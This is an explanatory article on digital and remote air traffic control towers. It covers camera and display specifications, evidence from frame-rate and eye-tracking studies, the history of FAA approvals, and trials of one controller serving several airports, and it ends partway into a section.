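# Remote and digital air traffic control towers: AI support, human oversight and the explanation of automated recommendations

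## What a tower controller does and what a digital tower is

Air traffic controllers in an airport's tower manage aircraft and vehicles on the runways and taxiways, as well as aircraft flying nearby. The tower usually has a high room with windows on every side. A digital tower replaces the windows with cameras and screens, so controllers can work from a room at the airport or a building hundreds of kilometres away. Sweden put the first digital tower into full service in 2015. Norway now serves 14 airports from a single centre, and in November 2026 the United States announced the first two installations under its new approval programme.

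Once the view exists as video, software can analyze it too. It can detect a vehicle on the runway, raise an alarm, or propose the order in which aircraft should land and take off. It can also explain its proposals, but the explanations may not help, because a controller who reads one stops watching the runway for a few seconds. How much that matters depends on what the controller would otherwise be doing.

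### One arrival and one departure

On a quiet morning at an airport with one runway, a turboprop with passengers on board might be ready to leave while a light aircraft is four nautical miles from the runway, coming in to land, and a vehicle is on the runway checking for debris.

The controller looks first. She scans the runway, the approach path and the taxiways, and picks up binoculars for anything small or far off. She compares what she sees with the pilots' radio reports, with the radar display if the airport has one, and with the flight progress strips, the paper or electronic slips that carry each flight's details. The light aircraft needs more of her attention than the turboprop does. Its pilot is flying under visual flight rules, which means navigating and avoiding others by looking outside. As CANSO's *Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* (2023) points out, such traffic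 can manoeuvre unpredictably and is often small and hard to spot, through a window or on a screen. (CANSO is the trade body of the organisations that provide air traffic control.)

Then she makes a plan. Under international procedures, an arrival normally may not cross the start of the runway until the departure ahead of it has taken off and either passed the far end or turned away. At 90 knots, the light aircraft will reach the runway in two minutes and forty seconds. The vehicle needs about a minute to reach an exit, and the turboprop would then need perhaps ninety seconds to roll onto the runway, take off and get clear. That leaves ten seconds, which one slow radio reply would use up, so she decides to land the light aircraft first.

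She carries out the plan by issuing instructions and clearances. A clearance is spoken permission to do one specific thing. She tells the driver to leave the runway and the turboprop's crew to hold short of it. Each repeats the instruction back, and she listens for mistakes. Once the driver reports that the vehicle is off the runway and she has seen that it is, she clears the light aircraft to land and tells its pilot the wind direction and speed.

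She then checks that everyone is doing what they agreed to do. The turboprop should be stopped behind its painted line. The light aircraft should touch down, slow and turn off the runway. If the vehicle had stalled on the runway, she would have told the light aircraft's pilot to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and trying again. Once the runway is free, she clears the turboprop for take-off, watches it climb away and hands it over to the controller of the next piece of airspace.

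### Situational awareness, and three kinds of message

Through all of this, the controller maintains situational awareness. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, who divided it into three levels in 1995.

- Level 1 is perception. The controller sees a vehicle on the runway and a light aircraft on the approach.
- Level 2 is comprehension. She grasps that the two are in conflict, because the aircraft is about to need the piece of ground on which the vehicle is driving.
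- Level 3 is projection. She expects the vehicle to be off in a minute and the aircraft to arrive well after that, so the landing will work, and a take-off squeezed in before it probably will not.

A controller can succeed at one level and fail at the next. She may see the vehicle but think it is on the taxiway beside the runway, which is a failure at level 2. Or she may understand the conflict but misjudge how long the vehicle will take to clear the runway, which is a failure at level 3.

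Suppose that the vehicle does stall and that the tower has AI support. When the light aircraft is thirty seconds out, a red box appears around the vehicle and a tone sounds. This is an alert, a system message that something needs attention now. A recommendation is an action or an order of aircraft that the system proposes and the controller may accept, change or reject. Two minutes earlier, for example, the system might have recommended "arrival first, then the turboprop". An explanation is information about why the system produced an alert or recommendation. For this recommendation, a line on the display could show that the turboprop, if it went first, would depart only ten seconds before the light aircraft arrived.

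The explanation helps the controller check the recommendation. If the vehicle is already turning off the runway, she can see that the ten seconds are based on an outdated position and that there is more room than the software has calculated. She could not tell this from the recommendation alone. But the explanation takes time to read, and a plausible reason may persuade her to stop checking.

### From the window to the screen

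*Digital Tower (DT) Systems*, a page from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the cameras as a source of the information that controllers now get by looking out of the windows. The tower's other equipment stays. A digital tower therefore has a chain of parts that a conventional tower lacks, with the familiar tools at the end of it.

London City Airport is a busy airport with a digital tower. According to the trade magazine Future Airport, a mast at the airfield carries 16 high-definition cameras and sensors that provide a 360-degree view. Independent fibre networks carry the pictures and sound to the Swanwick control centre of NATS, the British air traffic control provider, where 14 displays show the pictures as a panorama. The system overlays call signs, heights and speeds from radar data, so a controller can identify an aircraft without looking down at a second display.

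Other parts replace what a controller in a conventional tower does with her hands or body. A camera that pivots and zooms serves as binoculars. Microphones relay engine noise, which helps her locate small aircraft. She still talks to pilots by radio, but the link between her desk and the airport now has to carry the speech, as well as her commands to the runway lights and to the signalling lamp used for aircraft without a working radio.

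Some tasks are harder in a digital tower. CANSO observes that a controller in a glass room can walk to another window for a better angle, while a controller in a digital tower can only use the angles that the installed cameras provide. Many systems also compress the 360-degree view onto screens that span 180 or 220 degrees, so a 90-degree turn at the airfield appears as 45 to 55 degrees in the control room. Two controllers at one desk need rules about who steers the zoom camera. The technical specification sets how sharp the picture must be and how much delay is acceptable.

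### Where the controller sits and how many airports she serves

People often say "remote tower" for all of this, but the FAA now uses "digital tower" instead because "remote" wrongly implied that the facility had to be away from the airport. Bartow Executive Airport in Florida has an on-site digital tower, with its controllers working at the airport. The nearby Winter Haven airport is to have a remote tower, with its controllers in the same building at Bartow, according to AIN's *FAA Tests While Winter Haven Preps Remote Tower* (2025).

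Controllers use a back-up digital tower, or contingency tower, when a fire, an evacuation or building work makes the main tower unusable. They normally work in the conventional tower. CANSO reports that the back-up towers now in operation handle the same traffic levels as the towers they stand in for. Airports can also add cameras to a conventional tower to cover a blind spot, without moving the controllers.

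The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes single mode, in which a digital tower serves one airport, from multiple mode, in which it serves two or more simultaneously. CANSO applies the term to individual controllers, who work in multiple mode when they handle more than one airport at the same time. A remote tower centre serving a dozen airports may therefore have no multiple mode at all, if each airport has its own controller at its own desk. A centre described as serving 14 airports does not have one controller handling all of them.

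### From Sweden in 2015 to late 2026

Remote service is older than the digital tower. According to CANSO, Japan has provided flight information to some airports from a distance since 1974, while development of the camera-based concept began in the early 2000s. Sweden approved the first digital tower for full air traffic service in April 2015, with controllers at Sundsvall serving the small airport of Örnsköldsvik. Scandinavian Mountains Airport, also in Sweden, opened in 2019 and has never had a conventional tower. Future Airport credits it with being the first airport with a digital tower, but Örnsköldsvik's was approved four years earlier. In 2021, London City became the first major international airport to use a digital tower. It had handled 5.1 million passengers in the last year before the pandemic.

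The largest centre is at Bodø in northern Norway, and sources differ on its size. Several give 15 airports, the number in the original plan. *Digital towers*, a 2026 page by the state-owned airport operator Avinor, lists 14 in operational service. Its list of start dates shows eight at the end of 2022, eleven from February 2023 and 14 since April 2025. Six more towers and a new airport at Mo i Rana are to bring the total to 21.

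In February 2026 Avinor also began a trial of multiple mode at Bodø with four pairs of airports. The trial uses flight information officers (Avinor, 2026), who tell pilots about the weather, the runway and other traffic but do not issue clearances. It therefore provides only indirect evidence of what one controller could handle.

The FAA announced that digital towers were operating at Bartow and at Kenai Municipal Airport in Alaska. PJ Media's *America's First Digital Control Towers Are Online* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 November 2026. The FAA had issued its first design approval to the supplier Frequentis in September. According to AVweb, the approval initially covers only single-runway airports in Class D airspace, the controlled airspace around smaller airports with a tower. Five more airports, none of which has a control tower today, are to follow: Winter Haven and Venice in Florida,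 and one each in Maryland, North Carolina and Colorado.

### Why "first in the United States" needs qualifying

Leesburg Executive Airport in Virginia had a digital tower for five years, so the towers the FAA activated in Florida and Alaska are not literally the first to operate in the country. Military Aerospace's *FAA activates first digital air traffic control towers in Florida and Alaska* repeats the FAA's claim that they are.

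The Swedish company Saab installed its equipment at Leesburg Executive Airport in 2015, and the Town of Leesburg's *History of the Remote Tower Program at Leesburg Executive Airport* dates continuous daily service from June 2018. The airport handled more than 75,000 movements a year, according to the Town's *Leesburg Executive Airport Air Traffic Control Talking Points*. In September 2021 the FAA found the system "operationally viable" for small single-runway airports. In February 2023 it announced that it would end the service, and a mobile tower took over on 22 June, according to AIN's *Virginia's Leesburg Moving On from Its Remote Air Traffic Control Tower* (2023).

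The FAA's *Plan and Schedule for System Design Approval of Remote Tower Systems* (2023), a report to Congress, uses "viable" to mean that controllers could use the system under routine conditions. Design approval also requires evidence that the hardware and software will not mislead the controller when something goes wrong. This difference explains the reversal. The FAA released its technical requirements to suppliers only in February 2022, years after Saab had built the system, and Saab had to create documents retroactively. A year later it gave up. In *FAA System Design Approval of Saab Remote Tower System*, a letter to the agency, Saab vice president Gerry (2023) promised continued support for the equipment at Leesburg and asked for a limited approval so that service could continue. The FAA refused to keep an unapproved prototype running because it could not rule out that the system would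 show controllers false or misleading information.

The town objected that it knew of no safety incident attributable to the system. Both positions can be true, because five years of good service are evidence of how the system performs on ordinary days but reveal little about a rare fault, such as a picture that freezes while still looking live. As a result, the FAA now tests suppliers' systems at its technical centre in New Jersey before any airport depends on them.

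Bartow and Kenai are therefore the first digital towers under the FAA's approval programme. Fort Lauderdale had a camera-based system for ramp control before Leesburg's daily service began, according to FLYING's *Coalition Pushes for Remote and Digital Air Traffic Control Towers*, but ramp control guides aircraft around the gates and does not cover the runway.

Experience abroad is not conclusive for the United States either. The FAA notes that many foreign systems serve quiet airports with scheduled traffic and certified radar displays, whereas it intends to approve digital towers that work without radar. Controllers in those towers would have to rely more on the camera picture for situational awareness.

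### Why operators want them

Operators give three main reasons: cost, staffing and service at airports that have no tower. The evidence behind them is uneven.

One argument for digital towers is that they could serve small airports that have no control tower. Airport Improvement (2025) reports that only about 600 of more than 5,000 American airports have a tower, because the rest cannot afford one or do not meet the FAA's criteria. These figures don't show how well digital towers would serve the other airports. Aircraft movements at Leesburg grew by 47 per cent between fiscal years 2019 and 2022, and the town credits its remote tower, but it was campaigning to keep the service and offered no comparison with similar airports.

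The available cost figures are mostly prices. Bartow's system cost $6.1 million, all paid by the state of Florida (Woolson, 2025, *Bartow Executive Redefines Air Traffic Control With Digital Tower*). Judging whether that saved money would require the price of a conventional tower on the same site and the running costs of both. Avinor argues that many Norwegian towers are due for renovation or replacement and that going digital avoids part of the cost. This is plausible, but Avinor gives no amount. In the benefits chapter of its guidance, CANSO promises significant savings in construction and maintenance, also without amounts. Contributors to the guidance include Saab, Frequentis and other suppliers. None of these sources provides an independent comparison of costs before and after.

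Staffing savings are the easiest to explain, but none of these accounts gives an independent figure for them. A small airport pays for someone to be in the tower all day, however few aircraft come. A centre can pool its controllers, cover an absence from the next desk and recruit in a town where controllers want to live. Pooling is limited because a controller needs a separate licence endorsement for each airport. As long as every open airport needs its own controller at a desk, pooling can reduce the number of staff on the rota but not the number of desks. The larger saving Avinor is aiming for comes from having one controller handle several airports from the same desk.

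## Specifying the camera view that replaces the window

Buyers have to specify the picture on a desk's screens, whether the desk serves one airport or several. Sharper images and more images per second both need more capacity on the link from the airport, so improving one leaves less capacity for the other. Buyers therefore have to work out which of the controller's tasks each setting supports.

Ellis and Liston, vision researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, describe how tower controllers use visible motion, including the rate at which a landing aircraft slows down, to keep aircraft apart. A camera view can be sharp enough to show an aircraft but too jerky to show how quickly it is slowing down.

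Most of the minimum values below come from two documents. The first is EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2018), or ED-240A. EUROCAE is a European membership body that writes voluntary standards for aviation equipment. *ED-240B* (2023) has since replaced ED-240A. The second is the FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-federal Applications* (2024), a draft for single-runway airports in Class D airspace.

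### Camera position and field of view

The camera's position determines its distance from everything the controller needs to see. In an example from EUROCAE, an operator wants controllers to recognise a medium-sized aircraft 4 nautical miles, or 7,408 metres, from the start of the runway. The camera stands well beyond the start of the runway, so it has to cover 11,400 metres. A mast nearer the start would shorten that distance but lengthen the one to the far end. Poor siting can prevent the controller from seeing arrivals early, or hide a taxiway behind a terminal, in which case the airport needs a second camera site.

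The mast must also stay still, because a slight sway shifts distant objects on the screen. The FAA requires a steady picture in winds of 56 miles per hour, or 45 miles per hour with half an inch of ice on the mast.

The FAA also requires a continuous 360-degree view from one fixed viewpoint. If the view had a gap, a controller could lose sight of an aircraft flying the circuit, the rectangular path around the runway that pilots use to practise landings. The height of the view matters too, because an aircraft that abandons its landing and goes around may climb out of the top of the picture. The FAA recommends that designers consider the distortion caused by compressing the full circle onto a narrower wall of screens, but it sets no limit on that distortion.

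### Pixels per degree

A camera that spreads 60 degrees of the airfield over 1,920 pixels provides 32 pixels per degree, so each pixel covers 1.9 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). *Effects of Lower Frame Rates in a Remote Tower Environment* (Jakobi and Hagl, 2018) gives a similar figure, 2 arcminutes, for the cameras that DLR, the German Aerospace Center, used at Braunschweig airport. A healthy eye resolves about one arcminute, so a camera would need 60 pixels per degree to match it.

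The number of pixels that a distant target covers is approximately:

57.3 × (size ÷ distance) × pixels per degree

The factor of 57.3 converts the ratio of size to distance into degrees. The table applies the formula to an airliner, a light aircraft and three of the example targets in EUROCAE's standard. The last column is for a lens that magnifies seven times, the minimum in the FAA's draft.

| Target | Distance | Angle in arcminutes | Pixels at 32 per degree | Pixels with 7× optical zoom |
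|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 34 m wingspan | 10 km | 11.7 | 6.2 | 44 |
| Medium turboprop from the front, 7 m | 11.4 km | 2.1 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Light aircraft, 1.2 m wide fuselage | 5 km | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Person, 0.5 m wide | 1 km | 1.7 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Debris, 0.3 m wide | 1 km | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

An object smaller than a pixel can still be visible in the image. The camera averages the light across each pixel, so a fuselage 0.4 pixels wide and tall fills about a sixth of the pixel's area and changes its brightness about a sixth as much as an object filling the whole pixel would. A controller would probably miss the fuselage against a hazy sky, but might see the aircraft's landing light. The same fuselage would also be hard to see through a window because, at 0.8 arcminutes, it is slightly too small for the eye to resolve.

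Seeing that something is there is only the first of three tasks. The FAA separates them as follows:

- To detect is to determine that an object is present.
- To recognise is to tell its general class, such as person, vehicle or aircraft.
- To identify is to tell which particular person, vehicle or aircraft it is.

The distinction goes back to John Johnson, who studied image-forming systems for the US Army in 1958. Engineers commonly convert his results into the number of pixels needed across a target for observers to succeed about half the time: about two for detection, eight for recognition and thirteen for identification. By that rule, the airliner in the table has enough pixels across its wings for detection but too few for recognition. The turboprop has too few even for detection without zoom, and just enough for recognition with it.

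Late detection leaves the controller less time to fit an arrival into the sequence. If she cannot recognise an object beside the runway, she may not know whether it is a vehicle or an animal. Failing to identify an aircraft matters when two similar light aircraft are waiting and only one has permission to go. EUROCAE leaves identification out of its standard on the grounds that cameras alone can hardly achieve it unless the registration mark is legible.

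Matching the resolution of the human eye in every direction would take 21,600 pixels around the full circle instead of 11,520, and about three and a half times as many pixels in every image. EUROCAE does not ask for this because it argues that a view can be good enough for safe control without equalling human vision, and that increasing the resolution may lower the frame rate.

How much detail a controller can see also depends on the size of the screens and how far away she sits. *A Field Study on Safety Performance of Apron Controllers* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) compared three set-ups at Guangzhou's Baiyun airport: a conventional tower, a digital tower with a 23-metre panoramic screen, and the same digital tower with only a 23-inch monitor for the outside view. Apron controllers direct aircraft around the parking area, so the study does not cover runway control. The researchers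 selected 27 records from two-hour shifts, nine from each set-up. A controller handled about 78 aircraft in a recorded shift.

Eye tracking showed that controllers directed 28 per cent of their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) at the outside view in the conventional tower, 39 per cent with the large screen and 24 per cent with the small one. They looked at the electronic flight strips more with the small screen than with the large one. A poor view may therefore lead controllers to use their other instruments more, which is a problem for towers that have few of them.

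Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety performance in the digital tower was no worse than in the conventional one, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. Controllers' reactions slowed over a shift in all three set-ups, with no significant difference between them. With only nine records per set-up, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also did not test whether controllers had noticed particular aircraft or understood a developing conflict.

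### Frame rate and the judgement of braking

A landing aircraft that brakes hard can leave the runway at an early exit, which frees the runway for the next aircraft. If the controller wrongly expects it to miss the exit, she wastes time. Wrongly expecting it to make the exit is more dangerous, because she may clear another aircraft to use a runway that is still occupied.

Ellis, Fürstenau and Mittendorf, in *Determination of Frame Rate Requirements for Video-panorama-based Virtual Towers*, tested thirteen active tower controllers on judging whether a landing aircraft would stop before the end of the runway. Fürstenau and Ellis (2015) describe the experiment in detail in *Videopanorama Frame Rate Requirements Derived from Visual Discrimination of Deceleration*. Each controller watched 60 simulated landings of an Airbus A319 at Braunschweig and pressed a key once they had decided. The aircraft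 stopped in time in 20 landings and overran the runway in 40. The controllers were in three groups of four or five, and each group saw only one frame rate. They typically answered ten or eleven seconds after touchdown.

| Frames per second | Stopping aircraft that controllers expected to overrun | Overrunning aircraft that controllers expected to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | 14% |
| 12 | 45% | 11% |
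| 24 | 22% | 6% |

Controllers in the two groups with lower frame rates said the aircraft seemed to move too fast, which fits their tendency to predict overruns. An aircraft touching down at 70 metres per second travels about 12 metres between frames at 6 frames per second and about 3 metres at 24. Fürstenau and Ellis suspect that the larger jumps disturb the short-term visual memory people use to judge speed, though they say they cannot confirm this from their data.

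In the simulation, 40 per cent of predicted stops ended in an overrun at 6 frames per second, and 13 per cent did at 24. These percentages do not apply to a working airport because two-thirds of the simulated landings were overruns. Real overruns are rare, so a prediction that an aircraft will stop is nearly always correct.

It is unclear how many frames per second would be enough. Fürstenau and Ellis extrapolate from the trend in errors to a minimum of 35 to 40, and one of their other analyses points towards 60. But they tested nothing above 24 and based each curve on three points. They also made no comparison with a real window, so some of the errors at 24 frames per second may come from the difficulty of the task. *Model-Based Analysis of Two-Alternative Decision Errors* (Fürstenau, Mittendorf and Friedrich, 2014) reports an earlier field test in which controllers judged aircraft manoeuvres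 less well from a video panorama than from the conventional tower. That test does not show how much of the difference was due to frame rate, because a video panorama differs from a window in other ways too.

Jakobi and Hagl used different tasks and reached a less strict conclusion. They showed seven controllers recorded traffic from Braunschweig at 2, 5, 10 and 15 frames per second. The distance at which controllers first saw an arriving aircraft, or lost sight of a departing one, did not change measurably with the frame rate. But only three of the seven could make out a fuel truck's flashing light satisfactorily at 2 frames per second, compared with six at 5. At 2 frames per second the camera takes a picture every half second, so it can miss a short flash. The controllers agreed that they could control the traffic at 5 frames per second or more, but not at 2.

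The two experiments are compatible, because a few frames per second are enough to see that an aircraft is there, while judging its braking takes many more. The difference matters because suppliers can lower the frame rate to make the picture sharper. *What is a reasonable Video Update Rate for Remote Tower Control?*, published by remote-tower.eu, reports that systems on the market ranged from 5 to 30 frames per second when EUROCAE's working group looked for a minimum. EUROCAE's 2018 edition leaves the choice to the operator as long as controllers can do their work, with a technical minimum just above one frame per second. The FAA requires at least 25, which is barely above the fastest rate in the braking experiment, at which controllers still misjudged more than a fifth of the aircraft that stopped.

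### Delay

EUROCAE and the FAA both allow up to one second between an event at the airport and its appearance on the screen. The digital tower at Guangzhou had a delay of 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. EUROCAE took its limit from existing standards for ground surveillance sensors and considers it reasonable, but cites no experiment on how much delay controllers can tolerate.

Video delay matters most when the controller must react to something sudden, such as an aircraft rolling past its holding line while another is about to land. With a one-second delay, she has one second less to tell the second pilot to go around, and an aircraft at touchdown speed covers 70 metres in that time.

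The delay also has to stay steady. If the interval between images varies, which engineers call jitter, an aircraft moving at constant speed seems to speed up and slow down. A system can smooth this out by holding images briefly before displaying them, but this adds delay. Where an aircraft crosses from one camera's picture into the next, the FAA requires the two images to have been captured within one frame of each other. Otherwise, part of the aircraft could appear twice or not at all.

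### Contrast, zoom and infrared

Low contrast hides objects that are large enough to see. When the sun is low behind the final approach, a camera may show an arriving aircraft and the sky around it as a single white patch. The FAA requires a control for balancing the exposure, which it compares to drawing the shades in an ordinary tower. It also requires equipment to deal with rain, ice, insects and dust on the camera housing.

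The EUROCAE and FAA documents both specify performance in clear daylight of at least 10,000 lux, with visibility of at least 20 kilometres for EUROCAE and 10 kilometres for the FAA. EUROCAE chose these conditions because they are the easiest. Neither document sets detection distances for dusk, fog or snow. A system that fails in clear daylight will probably fail in worse conditions, but one that passes may still fail in them. Buyers therefore need trials at their own airport, in the weather they intend to operate in.

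With the zoom camera, a controller can check whether an aircraft's wheels are down or whether an apparent object on the runway is only a shadow. If the camera is slow, the check may come too late. The FAA requires it to turn 60 degrees in two seconds and 180 degrees in four, and both organisations require it to respond within a quarter of a second of the controller's command. The FAA also accepts digital zoom and binoculars pointed at the screen. These enlarge the image but add no detail, except where the camera records more pixels than the screen displays.

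Infrared cameras help controllers find people and animals on a dark airfield. A thermal camera records heat, so it may show a deer that an ordinary camera would miss. But it does not record the red and green of an aircraft's navigation lights, which controllers use to see which way the aircraft is facing. The FAA accepts only visible-light cameras for the required view and treats infrared as an optional supplement.

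### Sound

In a conventional tower, a controller may hear an engine start before she sees anything move. The FAA therefore requires microphones at the airfield and a sound delay under one second. It recommends that the sound lead the picture by no more than 45 milliseconds, lag it by no more than 60, and come from the matching direction.

Designers can also add sounds that don't exist at the airport. Aricò, Reynal and colleagues (2019), in *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation*, tested this with sixteen professional controllers in a simulated remote tower for Muret, a small airport in the south of France. Each controller worked two ten-minute scenarios, one of which was augmented. In that scenario, when an aircraft moved without permission, a repeating tone came from its direction until the controller turned their head towards it. For a runway incursion, the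 seat also vibrated.

The researchers recorded brain activity, skin conductance as a sign of arousal, and the controllers' own ratings of their workload. Augmentation raised the workload index calculated from brain activity, mainly around the directional tones, and arousal also rose. The controllers' own ratings barely changed, from 39 to 42 out of 100. Aricò and colleagues interpret the rise as greater engagement, but it could also mean that the controllers were startled.

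They also report faster reactions with augmentation, but they appear to have measured the time until the controller had dealt with the situation in the trials without it, and only the time until she turned her head the right way, which stopped the alarm, in the trials with it. The experiment therefore suggests that directional sound draws a controller's gaze, but does not show whether she resolves the conflict sooner. An experienced controller who watched the sessions saw no significant difference in performance. His workload ratings are unusable because the text describes an increase with augmentation, while the averages fall from 79 to 70.

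### What overlays add and what they hide

Labels and outlines drawn over the camera picture give the controller information that she can't get from the image alone. A call sign beside a distant aircraft identifies it when its markings are too small to read. An outline along the taxiway edges can show her where the pavement ends at night.

An overlay also covers part of the picture. At 32 pixels per degree, a label 96 pixels wide covers 3 degrees of the view. One kilometre away, that is 52 metres of airfield, enough to hide a vehicle. The FAA requires that overlays not interfere with the controller's work, and it recommends a single control that removes all optional overlays.

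A label can appear in the wrong place because its position may come from radar while the picture comes from a camera, and the two can have different delays. If they are one second apart, the label of an aircraft crossing the view at 70 metres per second, one kilometre away, sits 4 degrees, or nearly 130 pixels, from the aircraft and may appear to belong to another one. Boxes that software draws around moving objects can trail behind them for the same reason, and EUROCAE calls for synchronising the two streams. An aircraft without a transponder, the radio device that reports its identity to radar, may have no label, so the controller still has to scan the unmarked parts of the picture.

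### How the standards test the view

Neither EUROCAE nor the FAA prescribes one detection distance for every airport. Under the 2018 edition of EUROCAE's standard, the operator fills in a table. Each row lists an area, such as the final approach, a target with its dimensions, and the distances at which controllers must detect and recognise that target on the panorama and on the zoom camera. The supplier's system has to meet those distances. Under EUROCAE's *ED-240A Ch.1* (2021), the operator instead specifies which classes of object controllers must detect or recognise in which areas.

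The FAA first has the manufacturer state how far away controllers can detect, recognise and identify people, vehicles and small aircraft on each type of display. These distances must hold for a controller at the desk farthest from the screens and, on the main display, without zoom. The stated distances then limit where the manufacturer may install the system. A longer distance allows the mast to stand farther away but is harder to prove when the FAA evaluates the design. The agency derives its requirements from controllers' visual needs and an assessment of hazards, and is still revising them as the pilot programme continues.

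EUROCAE also refers operators to guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, for choosing the distances. EASA collected that guidance in *Easy Access Rules for Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2020) and opened a consultation on amendments with *Remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2022). Even when the picture meets the technical minimums, EUROCAE expects the operator to validate it with controllers at the airport, because compression, jitter and resolution can each meet their minimums and still combine to produce a poor view.

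### Frozen and delayed pictures

A frozen picture of a quiet airfield looks just like a live one, so controllers may not notice it as they would a black screen. They therefore need the system to measure how old the picture is.

Equipment at the airport stamps each image with the time, and a computer at the controller's end compares the stamp with its own clock. If the image is too old, or if no new one arrives, the system raises a warning. The clocks must agree for this to work, so EUROCAE and the FAA require the system to stay within a tenth of a second of an external time reference. EUROCAE allows two seconds between a failure and the warning. With the permitted one-second delay in the image, the picture may be three seconds old when the warning appears. An aircraft at touchdown speed travels 210 metres in that time.

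The comparison catches only faults that occur after the equipment has added the time stamp. If a camera keeps repeating an old image and the next device gives each copy a new stamp, the picture passes the check. Buyers should ask which device adds the time stamp and whether the system also examines the images themselves. A live sensor produces small random variations even when nothing on the airfield moves, so a series of identical images suggests that the picture has frozen.

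Partial faults need their own checks because a dropped data packet degrades only part of an image, and that part may show an aircraft. EUROCAE requires the system to monitor these losses continuously and notify the operator when they pass a threshold. It also requires a notice when jitter exceeds what the system can smooth out.

Under the FAA's draft, a visual and an audible alarm go off when all or part of the required view is lost, or when the system can no longer verify the picture (a loss of integrity). The system then switches to degraded mode, which it must show on the main display. The controller can mute the sound, but only maintenance staff can clear the alarm. The controller may keep using the remaining picture only if the airport's contingency plan or standard procedures cover that particular failure.

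## Deciding how many airports one controller may handle

A controller who can see one airport well on her screens could also serve a second from the same desk. Whether that is safe depends largely on how often both airports require her attention at once and what she can do when that happens.

### The possible arrangements

The simplest arrangement gives each open airport its own controller. In a variation called switching, a controller closes the service at one airport and then opens it at another. This suits airports whose few flights come at different times of day. Under EASA's *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023), switching still counts as single mode, because the controller never serves both airports at the same time. Avinor went further with what it calls advanced sequential operations, which it presented as a move towards multiple mode, according to Travel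 Advisor News' *Avinor's digital Remote Towers Centre moves step closer to multiple tower operations* (2023).

In multiple mode, the group of airports assigned to one desk can change during the day. A controller might start with airports A and B, take on C during a quiet hour, and pass A to a colleague when traffic there increases. A large centre may have a supervisor to make those changes.

### How often two airports need attention together

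Suppose two airports each have three movements an hour, at random times, and each movement needs six minutes of the controller's attention. An airport is active whenever a movement has started there in the past six minutes. The average number of starts in six minutes is 0.3, so the chance of none is e^−0.3, or 74 per cent, and each airport is active for the remaining 26 per cent of the time. If the two airports are independent, both are active at once for 26 per cent of 26 per cent, or about 7 per cent of the time, which is about 4 minutes an hour.

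With six movements an hour at each airport, both are active at once about 20 per cent of the time, or 12 minutes an hour. Doubling the traffic has tripled the overlap. Overlaps start about three times an hour instead of once, and each lasts around four minutes.

| Airports on the desk | Movements an hour at each | Time with two or more airports active | Minutes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 6.7% | 4.0 |
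| Three | 2 | 8.7% | 5.2 |
| Three | 3 | 16.7% | 10.0 |
| Two | 6 | 20.4% | 12.2 |

In the first two rows, spreading the same six movements over three airports instead of two adds about a minute of overlap, while doubling the traffic at two airports adds eight minutes. This fits EASA's report from European trials that total traffic and its complexity generally affect a controller's workload more than the number of airports does.

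Real traffic can overlap more or less often than these assumptions predict. Airlines often want an early departure from every small town, so flights at two airports may overlap at seven every morning. A different timetable could remove that overlap altogether. Bad weather also causes overlap, because delayed flights resume at both airports when fog lifts across the region.

In an emergency, such as when an aircraft can't lower its wheels, the controller may spend an hour on one aircraft instead of six minutes. If the other airport averages three movements an hour, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will have at least one during that time.

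The calculation also treats an inactive airport as needing no attention, although a controller still has to notice a vehicle that strays onto its runway. On the other hand, an overlap isn't dangerous in itself. A controller at a single busy airport often handles two aircraft at once by giving each a few seconds in turn. It is harder when she has to watch both in the same few seconds, such as when one aircraft is landing at one airport while another is taking off at the other.

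### The Irish live trials

Controllers in Dublin tried multiple mode with real traffic at Shannon and Cork, two airports about 150 miles away. The IAA (2017), which then ran Irish air traffic control, reports that the trials ran from June to August 2016, and that the team started with traffic as light as it is at night and increased it in steps. Cork had about 50,000 movements that year and Shannon about 25,000.

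Li, Kearney and colleagues analysed eye-tracking records from 32 of these live exercises in *How Much is too Much on Monitoring Tasks?* (2018). All the participants held licences for both airports. In eleven exercises the controller handled ground traffic at both airports, in eleven the runways and nearby aircraft at both, and in ten all of this work, which up to four controllers would normally share. The parts of the display for Shannon had purple borders, and those for Cork had green ones.

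The table gives the share of fixations on each display, calculated from the average counts that Li and colleagues report.

| Work at both airports | Outside view | Flight strips | Radar | Radio panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground traffic | 62% | 16% | 18% | 3% |
| Runways and nearby aircraft | 31% | 34% | 26% | 9% |
| All of it | 24% | 52% | 22% | 2% |

The busiest controllers looked at the camera picture least and relied on the strips instead. Strips are a sensible way to keep track of a plan, but they show only what someone has entered, so a vehicle that enters the runway without permission appears in the camera picture but not on the strips. The researchers made no comparable recordings of the same controllers handling one airport, so they couldn't separate the effect of the second airport from the effect of combining the ground and runway jobs.

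In two of the 32 exercises, the controller selected the wrong radio frequency, then noticed and corrected the mistake. A controller who makes this mistake may instruct the wrong airport's traffic or miss a call from the right one. Li and colleagues also found that controllers' pupils were widest when they looked at the radio panel, which the researchers interpret as a sign of mental load. But pupils also respond to brightness, and the pupil data cover only 17 exercises.

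Their most practical finding is that controllers wanted extra time between take-offs at the two airports, to watch the first aircraft roll and lift its nose before clearing the second. For two landings, the first aircraft should ideally be stable on its runway before the second is within one nautical mile of touchdown at the other airport. An airliner at 140 knots covers that mile in 26 seconds, which is all the time the controller has to turn to the second runway and check it.

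Li and colleagues conclude that one controller could do the work without compromising safety. Both local towers stayed fully staffed during the 32 exercises, ready to take over, and never had to. This is encouraging but weak evidence about rare events. Even if the local towers needed to intervene in 9 per cent of such exercises, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no interventions in 32. Kearney also worked for the IAA, which ran the trials and co-sponsored the research.

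In a later study, *Human performance assessment of a single air traffic controller* (Kearney, Li and Zhang, 2019), five remote tower controllers applied the Human Error Template, a checklist of ways each step of a task can go wrong. The method predicts errors, so it can guide the design of a desk, but it doesn't measure how often controllers make them.

### Simulations with two and three airports

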